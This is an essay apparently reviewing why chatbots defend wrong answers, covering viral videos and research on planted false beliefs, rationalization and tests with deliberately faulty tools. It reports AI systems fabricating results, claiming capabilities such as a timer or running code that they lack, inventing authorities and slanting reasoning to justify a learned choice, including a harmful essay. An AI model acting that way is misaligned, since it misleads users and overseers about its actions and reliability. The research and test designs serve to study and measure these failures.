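This is an excuse about process, and it depends on a fabricated observation, the program's supposed check. The excuse would be quite believable from a person with a laptop, because changing one digit of a large prime almost always gives a number that isn't prime. But a made-up number is almost never prime either, since only about 1 in 140 of the 150-digit numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 is prime. The tester's objection was therefore about as likely whether the model had miscopied a prime or invented a number, so it didn't favour either explanation.

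The model could have checked which tools it had and concluded that, without one for running code, it couldn't have run anything. It probably couldn't check how it had chosen the number, because OpenAI's system normally discarded the reasoning behind earlier replies. The honest answer was that it couldn't run code and must have made the number up.

ChatGPT's voice mode defended a similar claim in April 2026. Husk, a comedian who films himself giving ChatGPT simple tasks, had asked it to time a run. He jogged for a few seconds, and it gave his time as ten minutes and twelve seconds. Axios' *Why Husk is an influencer you should know* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed on a podcast that the voice model couldn't start a timer.

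Husk then played Altman's statement to ChatGPT, which replied that "some voice models might not have all the capabilities, but I do", according to The Mary Sue's *TikTok Fact-Checks ChatGPT About Its Timer Feature*. When Husk told it that Altman meant this model in particular, it still said it had a timer. It also denied that Altman was lying.

ChatGPT made an exception for itself by saying that Altman meant other models. This could have been true, because OpenAI had several voice models and a chatbot can't directly observe which one it is. Husk ran the obvious independent test by asking for another timer. He stayed in his chair, and ChatGPT reported that he had run for seven minutes and forty-two seconds. Because ChatGPT could make up the result, only someone with a clock could tell that it had failed.

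### A pen that stayed level

In *ChatGPT pen test yields unexpected results in 2026*, the YouTuber FatherPhi held a marker pen level with one end in each hand and asked ChatGPT what would happen if he let go with his right hand. ChatGPT, which could see him through his phone's camera, said the free end would swing down. He let go, and the pen stayed level.

The prediction relied on a hidden auxiliary assumption that the fingers of his left hand would act like a loose hinge, but they grip the marker. If the marker weighs 10 grams and is 14 centimetres long, two fingers pressing on it 2 centimetres apart can hold it level, each with a force no greater than the weight of about 35 grams. ChatGPT could have kept its account of gravity and said, "I assumed that your fingers would let it turn, but they are holding it firmly."

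ChatGPT instead said that it had seen the pen rotate "exactly as expected", and then that the pen was now angled downward. Neither had happened. When FatherPhi objected that the pen was still horizontal, ChatGPT rejected the experiment, saying that he must be holding both ends and had never truly let go. After he showed that his other hand was free, it said that he was balancing the pen so carefully that it stayed up, and that the pen would rotate if he shifted his grip.

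The last excuse adds an exception to the prediction. It is the best of the series because it accepts what happened and connects it with FatherPhi's grip, but it is still wrong, since a pen held at one end isn't balancing. It was the latest in a series of explanations, each of which ChatGPT dropped only when FatherPhi contradicted it, though someone who read only this reply might take it for an honest attempt to explain a surprise.

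Science News reports that Gemini and xAI's Grok made the same prediction and struggled in similar ways in separate videos. It concludes that vision was not the problem, because the chatbots could easily identify the pen's colour and brand. That evidence doesn't establish this, because someone can read a brand name from a single frame but has to compare several to see whether a pen has moved. Understanding AI's *ChatGPT gets confused easily in Advanced Voice Mode* found that ChatGPT could reliably count up to about eight objects in a single image, but concluded that it understood its surroundings much less well than OpenAI's demonstrations suggested.

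Poor tracking of movement wouldn't explain why ChatGPT also described a level pen as angled downward, because one clear frame should be enough to see that the pen is level. To find the cause, someone could show the same chatbot a level pen without first asking for a prediction. If it called the pen level, the earlier prediction probably influenced its report, but if it called the pen tilted, the error came from its vision.

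The videos don't reveal exactly which models were running. In July 2026, OpenAI announced a family of voice models that didn't support video, and kept the older voice modes available for people who needed it (*Introducing GPT‑Live*, 2026), so FatherPhi must have used one of the older modes. In April 2026, Advanced Voice Mode told another user that it ran on GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. That is plausible, although chatbots often get their own names wrong. Science News doesn't give versions for Gemini or Grok.

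### Three e's in "seventeen"

*ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video that Husk posted in September 2026, in which ChatGPT's voice mode wrongly said that it was GPT-6. An OpenAI employee later explained that the model was GPT-Live-1, which is older and weaker.

Husk asked a chatbot how many times the letter e appears in "seventeen". It said three, spelled the word correctly, and repeated that there were three. Husk told it that there were four and that it had just spelled them out. It eventually said "Alright", but when he asked whether it now agreed, it said no, there were still three.

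Many viewers called this gaslighting, but ChatGPT didn't offer any excuse, such as that it was using another spelling or that Husk was testing it. It kept its answer without changing any auxiliary assumption, so this wasn't a rescue. The closest type is "no uptake", even though ChatGPT replied to every objection.

ChatGPT could have checked the answer by numbering each e as it spelled the word. It could also have passed the question to a stronger model, which GPT-Live-1 can do with harder questions, but the OpenAI employee said it hadn't done so in this conversation. When Husk asked why a user's objection didn't trigger the handoff, the employee called it a "good point".

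A chatbot would have some reason to doubt what Husk says. The Mary Sue reports that in another video he falsely told ChatGPT he had turned on a filter that made his face ugly, and ChatGPT agreed that he looked ugly when it should have relied on the picture. But in the "seventeen" case, ChatGPT kept defending its answer even though its own spelling of the word showed the mistake, so it didn't need to trust Husk at all.

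ChatGPT also didn't consistently answer that the word has three e's. HASTAC's *AI Has No Sense of Humor (But some TikTok Comics Do!)* (2026) describes an earlier video in which ChatGPT's count varied between none, two, four and five. When GPT-Live-1 came out in July, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker* reported that it told Husk there were two. So in September, ChatGPT was defending an answer that it might not have given in another conversation, and a long-held belief is unlikely to explain why it stuck to that answer.

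OpenAI replaced the model in October. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company describes GPT-Live-1.1 as more reliable at recognizing letters and digits. This seems to refer to details that a user reads aloud, such as reference numbers. A model could still miscount the e's in a word after recognizing every letter correctly.

### What a viral conversation is evidence of

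One authentic conversation is enough to show that a type of response occurs. Chatbots have blamed a user's phone, dismissed real news as fake, and invented a copying mistake, so a classification of their responses needs to include all three. Video is better evidence than a screenshot, which is easy to edit and may leave out an instruction that prompted the behaviour.

It is much harder to learn how often this happens. OpenAI says that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through its voice and dictation features. If ChatGPT absurdly defended a wrong answer to only one in a million of them, there would still be at least 150 such conversations every week, and people are far more likely to post those than the ones in which ChatGPT corrected itself. Axios reports that the number of reactions to Husk's posts regularly exceeds 10 percent of his follower count, while the average for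 accounts of his size is under 1 percent. It also warns against concluding from a missing timer that AI is useless.

Transluce found the laptop claim in roughly 7 percent of its conversations, but its testers were looking for false claims of this kind, so the rate in ordinary use was probably lower. In Lee's experiment, where nobody tried to provoke the models, open excuses were very rare.

The cases are also a poor guide to current models. Companies replace the models behind a product without changing its name, and one product can use several models at once. Someone who watched the "seventeen" video might reasonably have blamed GPT-6, since ChatGPT had named that model. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* now lists GPT-Live-1.1 for live conversations, so even a video from September shows a model that the voice feature no longer uses by default.

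A recorded conversation also usually can't explain why a chatbot defended its answer, because too many things change at once. Karpathy's conversation comes closest because he changed one setting, and the model then gave up an answer it had defended against everything he had shown it. This suggests that the model could revise its answer but gave more weight to its own search results than to his documents. However, he did this only once, with a version of the model that may never have been released to the public.

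## Why models keep wrong answers and invent reasons for them

Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what caused a model's excuse. To find the cause, they have to change one thing about the model or its training and see whether its behaviour changes. Jiang and colleagues gave models ten rounds of correct feedback and mostly ruled out possible causes, such as the familiarity of a topic or the length of a problem.

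Four explanations remain plausible. A model may have learned to treat what it is shown as possible manipulation by people. It may keep an answer because it is already in the conversation. Its developers may have rewarded it for sounding convincing. Or it may be imitating excuses in the human writing it was trained on. More than one of these could be true, and the wrong answer and the excuse may have different causes.

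### Suspicion learned from example responses

Researchers have come closest to finding a cause in the case of Gemini 3's disbelief about the date. Google DeepMind's interpretability team looked for the cause in supervised fine-tuning, where developers take a model that can already predict text and train it to imitate example responses to prompts. The disbelief could have come from the earlier training, the prompts or the responses.

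The team fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 random prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The prompts were always the same, but different models had written the responses. The team measured disbelief with 800 requests to summarize documents dated 2026.

The fine-tuned model doubted the date when it was trained on responses by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when it was trained on Olmo's responses to the same prompts. When the team used responses from other companies' models, including Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, the fine-tuned model's disbelief tended to be higher when the model that wrote the responses was more disbelieving. The trait therefore came largely from the responses.

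Only about 5 to 10 percent of the prompts mentioned dates, so the team tried changing just the responses to those.

| Responses to prompts that mention dates | Responses to all other prompts | Did the model doubt the date? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Yes |
| Olmo | Olmo | No |
| Gemini | Olmo | Yes |
| Olmo | Gemini | No |
| Prompts removed | Gemini | Yes, almost as much as before |

The last row is surprising because giving the model Olmo's responses to the date prompts got rid of the disbelief, but removing those prompts had almost no effect. The team thinks the model still learns the disbelief from related behaviour in the other Gemini responses. It doesn't know whether the model picks up milder examples of the same doubt or infers it from the general character of the responses. Either way, a developer who wants to remove such a habit may do better to add good examples than to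 delete bad ones.

This is the best experimental support for any of the four explanations, but it doesn't show where Gemini 3.1 Pro got the suspicion that it passed on. Blair's guess that Google had trained its models on many tests could still be right, since the experiment didn't address it. The team also measured whether the model doubted the date, which is different from how it reacts to proof. The Gemini 3 model that accused Karpathy of faking the news accepted the date once it could search the web. So fine-tuning may explain why these models start with the wrong year better than it explains how hard they defend it.

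### Arguing with a planted belief

Researchers can study how a model defends a wrong answer by giving it a false belief and then arguing with it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had one model write about 40,000 documents that treated a false claim as true, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, mixed with ordinary web pages. They did this separately for 24 claims.

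The model kept most of the beliefs even when the researchers told it that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. It also kept most of them through four rounds of argument with Claude 4 Sonnet. The beliefs it gave up, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, mostly contradicted basic knowledge. When the researchers only instructed an ordinary Llama to believe a claim, it often gave the claim up under the same pressure.

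One planted claim was that Kansas voters had passed an amendment removing abortion rights in August 2022, by 52 to 48 percent. In fact, 59 percent voted against it. Claude objected that a win that narrow could not have had such immediate legal consequences. Llama replied that the matter was "more nuanced" and pointed to high turnout in conservative rural counties.

Llama's defence was fairly reasonable given what it had read, though it looks like an ad hoc rescue. The four-point margin was hardly counterevidence, since the amendment had still passed, and Llama didn't invent the turnout, which was in the documents it had learned from. Some of its other replies were worse. When the researchers pointed out facts about the world that contradicted a planted belief, the model often said something like "this requires a nuanced understanding", which is vague enough to fit both the facts and the belief.

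Documents weakened the model's belief in the false claim more than arguments did. The belief fell substantially when a search tool returned a detailed account of the truth. But search results that supported a false claim also had a strong effect on an ordinary Llama model that otherwise rejected the claim, so the model may defer to whatever a search returns rather than recognize good evidence.

Models can also absorb a claim during training despite warnings about its source. Slocum and colleagues labeled every document as synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The labels weakened only the most absurd beliefs, even though the model could easily tell that such documents were false when asked. A model may therefore hold a wrong answer learned from a source that it would reject in a conversation.

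Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B to accept any false fact that appeared in a marked slot in its prompt. They counted a response as belief if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions about facts outside its training, the rate of belief rose from 9 percent in the original model to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000.

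Part of that increase reflects a change in whether the model discloses where the false fact came from. The original model sometimes went along with the false fact too, but almost always attributed it to the prompt. The trained model presented it as its own knowledge, invented authorities to support it, and dismissed the true account as outdated.

This is one of the few cases in which we can be fairly sure that a model is rationalizing. The slot produces the answer, since the model doesn't assert the false fact when the slot is empty, yet the model cites an authority that doesn't exist. It doesn't seem to be lying, because Sutradhar and Roger used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words and found no sign that it was registering the fact as false.

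These beliefs were easier to change than beliefs trained into a model one at a time. When a user asked whether the model was sure and then said that authoritative references stated the opposite, the model abandoned these beliefs more often.

*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026) reports that models given a false belief about what a user had asked for sometimes defended it by supposing the user was confused.

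### Whether an early answer holds a model back

A language model writes by continuing the text so far, including its own answers. An assistant that has written "The total is 4,318 euros" may therefore continue with text that agrees with it. An experiment by Kumaran and colleagues supports this idea. Choosing an answer made models more confident in it and less likely to change it.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards one option. Some hints came from an expert, and others were in a tag that labelled the option as correct. The rest made it look as if the model had already answered, for example with "The answer is (A)". The last kind caused the most switches to the suggested option.

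The comparison isn't quite fair because the user asked the model to explain its reasoning after the planted answer, while the other prompts asked it to think step by step. A request to explain an answer may imply that the answer should be defended.

Slocum and colleagues found a related effect when they asked models to criticize a text containing a planted belief. In some cases, a model was moderately better at finding the falsehood when told that another model had written the text. They also found that models switched between the planted belief and the truth in at most 10 percent of reasoning traces. This consistency is only weak evidence that the beginning of a trace influences the end, because someone who believes that cakes bake at 450°F will probably say so at both points anyway.

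Researchers can test whether the earlier text matters by stopping the model from using it. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) does this with ten open models, as part of a study of what happens when an answer loses its support. In the simplest task, the model has to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. The model picks B, then the user withdraws B's priority and asks again. B is still correct, because B also has the highest score. In other versions, another candidate scores highest and the model should switch.

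The table gives the average accuracy of the ten models on this task and three others when they answered without any reasoning.

| Task | Before the withdrawal | Afterwards, if the answer should stay | Afterwards, if it should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100% | 46.7% | 93.1% |
| Keeping track of events in a story (bAbI) | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% |
| Logic in everyday language (FOLIO) | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% |
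| Logic with artificial rules (ProofWriter) | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% |

In the candidate task, the models often abandoned an answer when the user withdrew one reason for it, even if the answer was still correct. This is partly understandable, because people rarely mention that a reason no longer holds unless it makes a difference. But the scores were still in the conversation, so the models had enough information to answer correctly. When the answer should have stayed the same, writing a short explanation first raised their accuracy from 46.7 to 74.5 percent. In some of the explanations that were still wrong, the model left out the candidate whose priority the user had withdrawn and compared only the other two.

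Park and colleagues then blocked attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier text, from the end of the prompt to the model's first answer. This should have made it easier to switch if the first answer was holding the model back, but when the models should have changed their answer, accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points in the candidate task and 16.4 points in the story task. When they should have kept it, the effect ranged from a gain of 0.9 points to a loss of 9.

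This is evidence against early commitment as a general explanation, but it isn't decisive. The block covered only the last position of the prompt, so the first answer could still influence the model by other routes. Park and colleagues also warn that other differences between the runs make causal conclusions difficult. Their models mostly gave up answers too readily, so there was little persistence for the block to reduce.

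An early answer may have a greater effect in long tasks. When Ríos-García and colleagues started agents near the end of a failed attempt, the agents seldom recovered on tasks that required inferring something unknown. An agent that has built twenty steps on a mistake would have to redo all of them, whereas a one-letter answer is easy to replace.

### Rewards, character and imitation

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely. If people or other models give higher scores to confident, well-argued responses, a model could learn to argue well for wrong answers too.

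In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) tested something close to this with Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. In one experiment, they rewarded it for recommending a smaller payoff now over a larger one later, then gave it written principles that favoured the later payoff. As training went on, the model followed the principles less and less, and increasingly distorted or downplayed them to justify the choice it had learned. The same happened when they reversed the preferences. In a separate experiment, they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, and it justified a racist essay by saying it would anger people and so lead to social change.

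Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated how slanted the reasoning was on a scale of 1 to 5. One of the researchers rated 50 of the same cases, and 46 of those ratings were within one point of Gemini's. The prompt in the payoff experiments is a bigger concern. It required the model to say which answer it thought was correct before going through the principles, an order that encourages after-the-fact justification. When Howe and Carroll simply told the model to follow the principles, slanted reasoning usually still increased, but less steadily.

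This experiment rewarded the model for its choice, and no part of the training required it to persuade anyone, but it still made excuses. A model can therefore try to justify not following an instruction without being rewarded for persuasiveness, though such a reward could still make the excuses better or more frequent.

Sutradhar and Roger show more directly how a reward can change the reasons a model gives. In a further stage of training, they rewarded Qwen3-8B for acting on the false fact without naming the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning trace. The model then mentioned the prompt less and kept to the false fact more often when users objected. Sutradhar and Roger point out that the model may have learned only to avoid mentioning the source, without believing the fact any more than before.

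Training can affect how easily a model backs down even when the training text has nothing to do with evidence. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. One version learned from the reactions of someone who feels incapable, and another from those of someone who feels capable. Other pairs covered feeling worthless or worthy, and unlovable or lovable.

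In Llama-3.1-8B, versions with a negative self-image changed their answers after pushback 11 to 47 percentage points more often than versions with a positive one. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, the difference was about 1 point at most. The Llama result was also unstable, with differences of 37, 11 and 47 points between the incapable and capable versions across three training runs that differed only in their random starting point. The measure counts any change of answer, so a higher figure could mean that the model gave in more often, corrected more mistakes, or both.

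Another effect was more consistent. In all three models, the incapable version was 9 to 14 points more likely than the capable one to stop instead of trying again after being told that its answer to a mathematics problem was wrong. A model's readiness to correct itself can therefore depend partly on the character its developers gave it. Wu and colleagues did not test how the models respond to contrary evidence, so it is unclear whether the capable versions would have made more excuses.

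Models may be imitating human excuses, but none of these experiments tests that idea. Some of the excuses make sense only for people. The pre-release version of o3 that claimed to have run code on its own laptop had no laptop, but programmers often mention theirs online. A test would train two models on copies of the same text, one with the excuses removed, and compare how the models respond to counterevidence.

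Imitation of human writing is also a poor explanation for the date disbelief. Olmo presumably learned from plenty of human writing too, but it didn't have the problem, and neither did Gemini 3 Flash after it was trained to imitate Olmo's responses.

### Whether the excuse is what holds the answer in place

Suppose a spreadsheet tool contradicts the assistant's total of 4,318 euros, and the assistant keeps its total, saying that the tool read an old file. The user then shows that the file is current. If the assistant gives up its total, the old file may really have been its reason, but if it keeps the total and says a discount explains the difference, it probably had some other reason all along.

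There is a lot of evidence that models leave out what influenced them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* cites a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that when reasoning models relied on a hint, they mentioned it less than 20 percent of the time.

 

How much written reasoning affects the answer seems to depend on the difficulty of the task, as the full title of *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) indicates. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer. A model can't easily multiply two long numbers without writing down the steps, so those steps probably produce the result. It can repeat 4,318 without writing any reasoning, so an excuse for keeping that number is more likely to have had no effect on the answer.

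Mirtaheri and Belkin looked for signs of this inside their models, using only cases in which the reasoning trace didn't mention the hint. They trained a classifier to predict, from a model's internal activity just before it began to reason, whether the model would switch to the hinted option. The classifier did about as well as another model, GPT-5 nano, that read the whole trace. When it used activity from the end of the reasoning, the classifier did better than GPT-5 nano.

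This suggests that the outcome was often largely settled before the model wrote any reasons, but predicting an outcome doesn't prove what caused it. The classifier may have detected that the model was unsure of its answer, and an unsure model is more likely to follow a hint whatever it then writes. Following an expert's hint can be sensible, but the model is at fault when it argues for the option without acknowledging the hint.

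Other researchers have looked for the point in a trace where a model settles on its answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that the steps after that point have little effect on the final answer. If an assistant settles on 4,318 again as soon as it reads the tool's result, and only then writes about old files, the old files aren't why it kept that answer.

Sometimes a model's stated reasons can't have produced its answer, because they support a different one. In one example from *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), the reasoning pointed to option B, but the model answered D.

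It is harder to show that an answer *does* depend on a stated reason. Researchers can alter a step and see whether the model still gets the question right, but a wrong answer might only mean that the change disrupted the model. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses a stricter criterion, in which each change should lead to one particular new answer if the model relies on that step. In the invoice case, changing the amount on one line from 200 to 250 euros should raise the total by exactly 50 euros.

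Even a trace that accurately records a model's reasoning can be slanted. Howe and Carroll point out that a model may actually work through the arguments it writes down but give weight only to those that favour the conclusion it learned to reach. Its excuse would then help keep it on that answer, even though a fair look at the same evidence might have led to a different one.

An explanation that a model finds after answering can still be a good one. People often reach an answer before they find the best argument for it, and that doesn't make the argument weaker. In Park and colleagues' candidate task, the model first chose B because B had priority. Once that reason was gone, B was still the correct choice because it had the highest score. A judge who penalized every change of reason would therefore favor the models that wrongly dropped B.

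The reply is right that the user can check whether the excuse is true without knowing the assistant's motives. But the user should give less weight to the mere fact that the assistant has an excuse. If it can think of a plausible one for nine out of ten wrong answers and for nine out of ten right ones, hearing an excuse gives the user no evidence about whether 4,318 is correct.

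## How a test could tell sound updating from rationalization

Researchers usually measure self-correction by comparing a model's accuracy before and after feedback. Suppose an office assistant gets 90 percent of invoice totals right on its own, and 95 percent after seeing a spreadsheet tool's results. It may have checked each result against its own working and changed its answer only when the tool's was better supported. But if the tool is 95 percent accurate, the assistant could get the same score by always copying the tool's figure.

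An experiment's design can also determine which way accuracy moves. Jiang and colleagues gave feedback only on wrong answers, so accuracy could rise or stay level but never fall. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) used a hidden program to replace one tool result with a plausible wrong one while a model solved mathematics problems. The fault cut Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 100 to 72 percent, and a compulsory second look before submitting brought it back to 100. The second look seems to have made the models better judges of their tool, but the fault affected only one call, so a model could also get the correct result by repeating the call, as happened in 11 of the 55 trials with the second look.

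Accuracy also depends on luck as well as good reasoning. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that a change of answer should be judged by the evidence the model had at the time, because credible evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer. For example, it is reasonable for an assistant to trust a tool with a good record, even when the tool turns out to be wrong. A test therefore needs to include many contradictions, so that luck evens out, and to examine the model's reasons as well as its answers.

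### Measures that already exist

One approach asks whether a model defends its confident answers more than its doubtful ones. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, calls this belief-consistency and sets no correct level of stubbornness, since that may depend on the task and the user. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, turned the idea into a score. They sorted a model's answers into ten equal groups by confidence, challenged each answer, and recorded how often the model kept its answer in each group. The score is the rank correlation between confidence and this keep rate, which without ties is:

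*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of groups and *d* is the gap between a group's rank by confidence and its rank by keep rate. A model scores 1 if every step up in confidence brings a higher keep rate, and −1 if the order is exactly reversed. One swap between neighbouring groups lowers a perfect score to 0.988.

The table sets this score beside the share of right and wrong answers that each model kept, averaged over four sets of questions.

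| Model | Belief-consistency | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | 69% | 61% | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 77% | 60% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 | 67% | 52% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | 61% | 27% | 0.34 |

GPT-4o mini was the most consistent model but the worst at keeping right answers and dropping wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least consistent and did best, but its lead is uncertain because much of it comes from a set of school mathematics problems on which it made only about 19 mistakes. Without that set, its difference is 0.18, GPT-4o's is 0.19, and GPT-4o mini still comes last.

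These rankings can diverge because the score depends only on order. A model that kept 99 percent of its most confident answers and 90 percent of its least confident ones could score a perfect 1 while rarely correcting itself. Confidence can also be a poor guide to truth. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.07 between reasoning models' confidence and their correctness. The score also depends heavily on how researchers measure confidence. On one set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.64 when Pal and colleagues measured confidence by how often it repeated an answer, and −0.89 when they used the probability it gave to the answer being true.

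A different measure needs no answer key. It uses the martingale property: someone who updates by Bayes's theorem expects their belief, on average, to stay where it is. In the invoice example, an assistant that is 90 percent sure of its sum has a 14.5 percent chance of a contradiction, which would lower its confidence to 31 percent, and an 85.5 percent chance of agreement, which would raise it to 100 percent. The average of these two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is still 90 percent.

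He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test for it by fitting a line through many changes of belief:

change in belief = *M* × starting belief + constant + error

If *M* is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise and those that start low tend to fall, so reasoning entrenches the model's initial view. The study measured *M* for forecasts, moral and political opinions, and decisions on academic papers, using a second model to identify the belief at each step. When six models from 2024 and 2025 reasoned step by step, *M* was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts and 0.10 for opinions. Forecasts were less accurate when *M* was further from zero.

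A positive *M* can come from underconfidence as well as entrenchment. Suppose an assistant assigns a probability of 0.7 to answers that are right 90 percent of the time and 0.3 to answers that are right 10 percent of the time, then looks them all up. Its average belief rises from 0.7 to 0.9 in the first group and falls from 0.3 to 0.1 in the second. That gives *M* = 1, although its only error was initial underconfidence. The link between higher *M* and worse forecasts counts against this explanation for He and colleagues' forecasting results, since an assistant that looks things up should become more accurate.

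An *M* of zero doesn't prove that a model is open-minded either, because a model that never changes its beliefs scores exactly 0. He and colleagues' only three negative *M* values all came from prompts that told the model to hold on to its first view, where one would expect the most entrenchment. He and colleagues studied only how models reason through material they already have, and left new outside evidence to later work.

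Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, compare a model's updates with Bayes's theorem directly. They ask the model how likely an outcome *X* is, how likely some evidence *E* would be if *X* were true, and how likely *E* would be if *X* were false. From these answers they calculate what the model ought to believe after seeing *E*:

P\*(*X*|*E*) = P(*E*|*X*)P(*X*) ÷ (P(*E*|*X*)P(*X*) + P(*E*|not *X*)(1 − P(*X*)))

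The gap between this figure and the model's stated belief is its Bayesian error. To isolate deference to the user, the model is told either that a named third person expects *X* or that the user does. The sycophancy score is the difference in log odds between the two replies. It was 0.08 for GPT-4o mini and 1.16 for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. Those shifts would raise a belief of 50 percent to about 52 and 76 percent, respectively.

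User pressure increased Bayesian error in models that already updated too much. It reduced the error in models that updated too little, although pressure is a bad reason to update. Pal and colleagues made a similar comparison with patients' medical records. Every model except GPT-4o predicted diabetes less accurately after seeing more of a record.

This method can detect incoherence, but an assistant can still give coherent numbers if it lowers its estimate of the tool's reliability only after seeing the result. To catch this, the tester has to know how reliable the tool really is.

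### Planting faults in a tool

Ma and colleagues report separate rates for right and wrong answers, which is a big improvement on a single accuracy figure. The rates would be easier to compare if the same challenge followed both kinds of answer.

A tester can arrange this by making a tool fail at random. The assistant first answers each question without the tool, then receives the tool's result. A hidden program has replaced 5 percent of these results with wrong figures. The tester tells the assistant the failure rate but not which results are wrong, and the assistant gives a final answer. Suppose its first answer is right on 900 of 1,000 questions.

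| First answer | Tool works | Tool fails |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 855 agreements | 45 contradictions |
| Wrong | 95 contradictions | 5 contradictions |

This assumes that a failed tool never happens to return the assistant's own wrong figure. There are then 145 contradictions, and the assistant's answer was right in 45 of them. Its score is the keep rate for right answers minus the keep rate for wrong ones:

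score = (right answers kept ÷ 45) − (wrong answers kept ÷ 100)

| Policy when the tool disagrees | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Score | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always blame the tool | 45 | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| Always yield | 0 | 0 | 0 | 950 |
| Yield only to a strong case | 45 | 47 | 0.53 | 950 |
| Weigh each case well | 40 | 15 | 0.74 | 976 |

The last column assumes that an assistant adopts the tool's answer whenever it gives up its own. An assistant that always blames the tool keeps all 100 wrong answers, and one that always yields loses all 45 right ones. Both score 0, and tossing a coin also scores 0 on average. The assistants in the two middle rows end with the same accuracy, although one never used its judgement and the other defended every right answer.

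A tester should still publish both keep rates. An assistant that kept 33 of the 45 right answers and none of the wrong ones would score 0.73, almost the same as the 0.74 in the last row, but it would make 12 bad decisions instead of 20. With only 45 right answers, the 0.74 also has a margin of error of about 0.12 either way, and reducing that to 0.05 would take more than 5,000 questions.

The design also shows how much an assistant should blame its tool. Up to a point, an assistant is right to trust the tool when they agree and doubt it when they disagree, because disagreement is evidence of a fault. Before the result appears, the chance of a fault is 5 percent. The tool has failed in 50 of the 145 contradictions, or 34 percent, and in none of the 855 agreements. Blaming the tool suggests bias only if the assistant does so in more than 34 percent of contradictions.

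How often the assistant should blame the tool for a contradiction depends on the assistant's own accuracy. If it got only half of its sums right, there would be 525 contradictions, and the tool would be wrong in about 10 percent of them. If it got 99 percent right, the tool would be wrong in 84 percent of the contradictions.

### Making the planted faults fair

An assistant can reason well and still score 0. If the planted figures look exactly like real ones and the assistant can't recheck anything, it can rely only on the failure rate. Its answer is right in 31 percent of contradictions, so it should give up its answer every time, and it will score 0. The test needs faults that a careful assistant could notice, such as a total that counts every row twice.

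Whether a model catches a planted error depends heavily on how noticeable the error is. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, planted false results in the tools of 14 models. When a search returned a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one, the models passed it on in 68 percent of cases on average. When it returned something unrelated, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, they did so in 13 percent. A test that used only one kind of error could therefore overstate or understate how easily a model is misled.

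Skill at the task also complicates the test. An assistant that is good at arithmetic can score well by adding the rows again, however it responds to evidence. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, warn that such ability distorts any consistency test that relies on an answer key. A fairer test would compare models on questions that each gets right about equally often.

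Models may also change an answer simply because someone asks again. The tester should therefore ask for a final answer on some questions without showing any result. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) uses a related control, comparing agents that receive misleading tool results with agents that receive no evidence. Persistent misleading results could make an agent perform worse than it would with no evidence.

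The tester must also decide whether the fault persists when the assistant runs the tool again. If it disappears, as in Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi's experiment, the assistant only has to repeat the call. A persistent fault tests judgement better because the assistant has to find another route, such as adding the rows itself.

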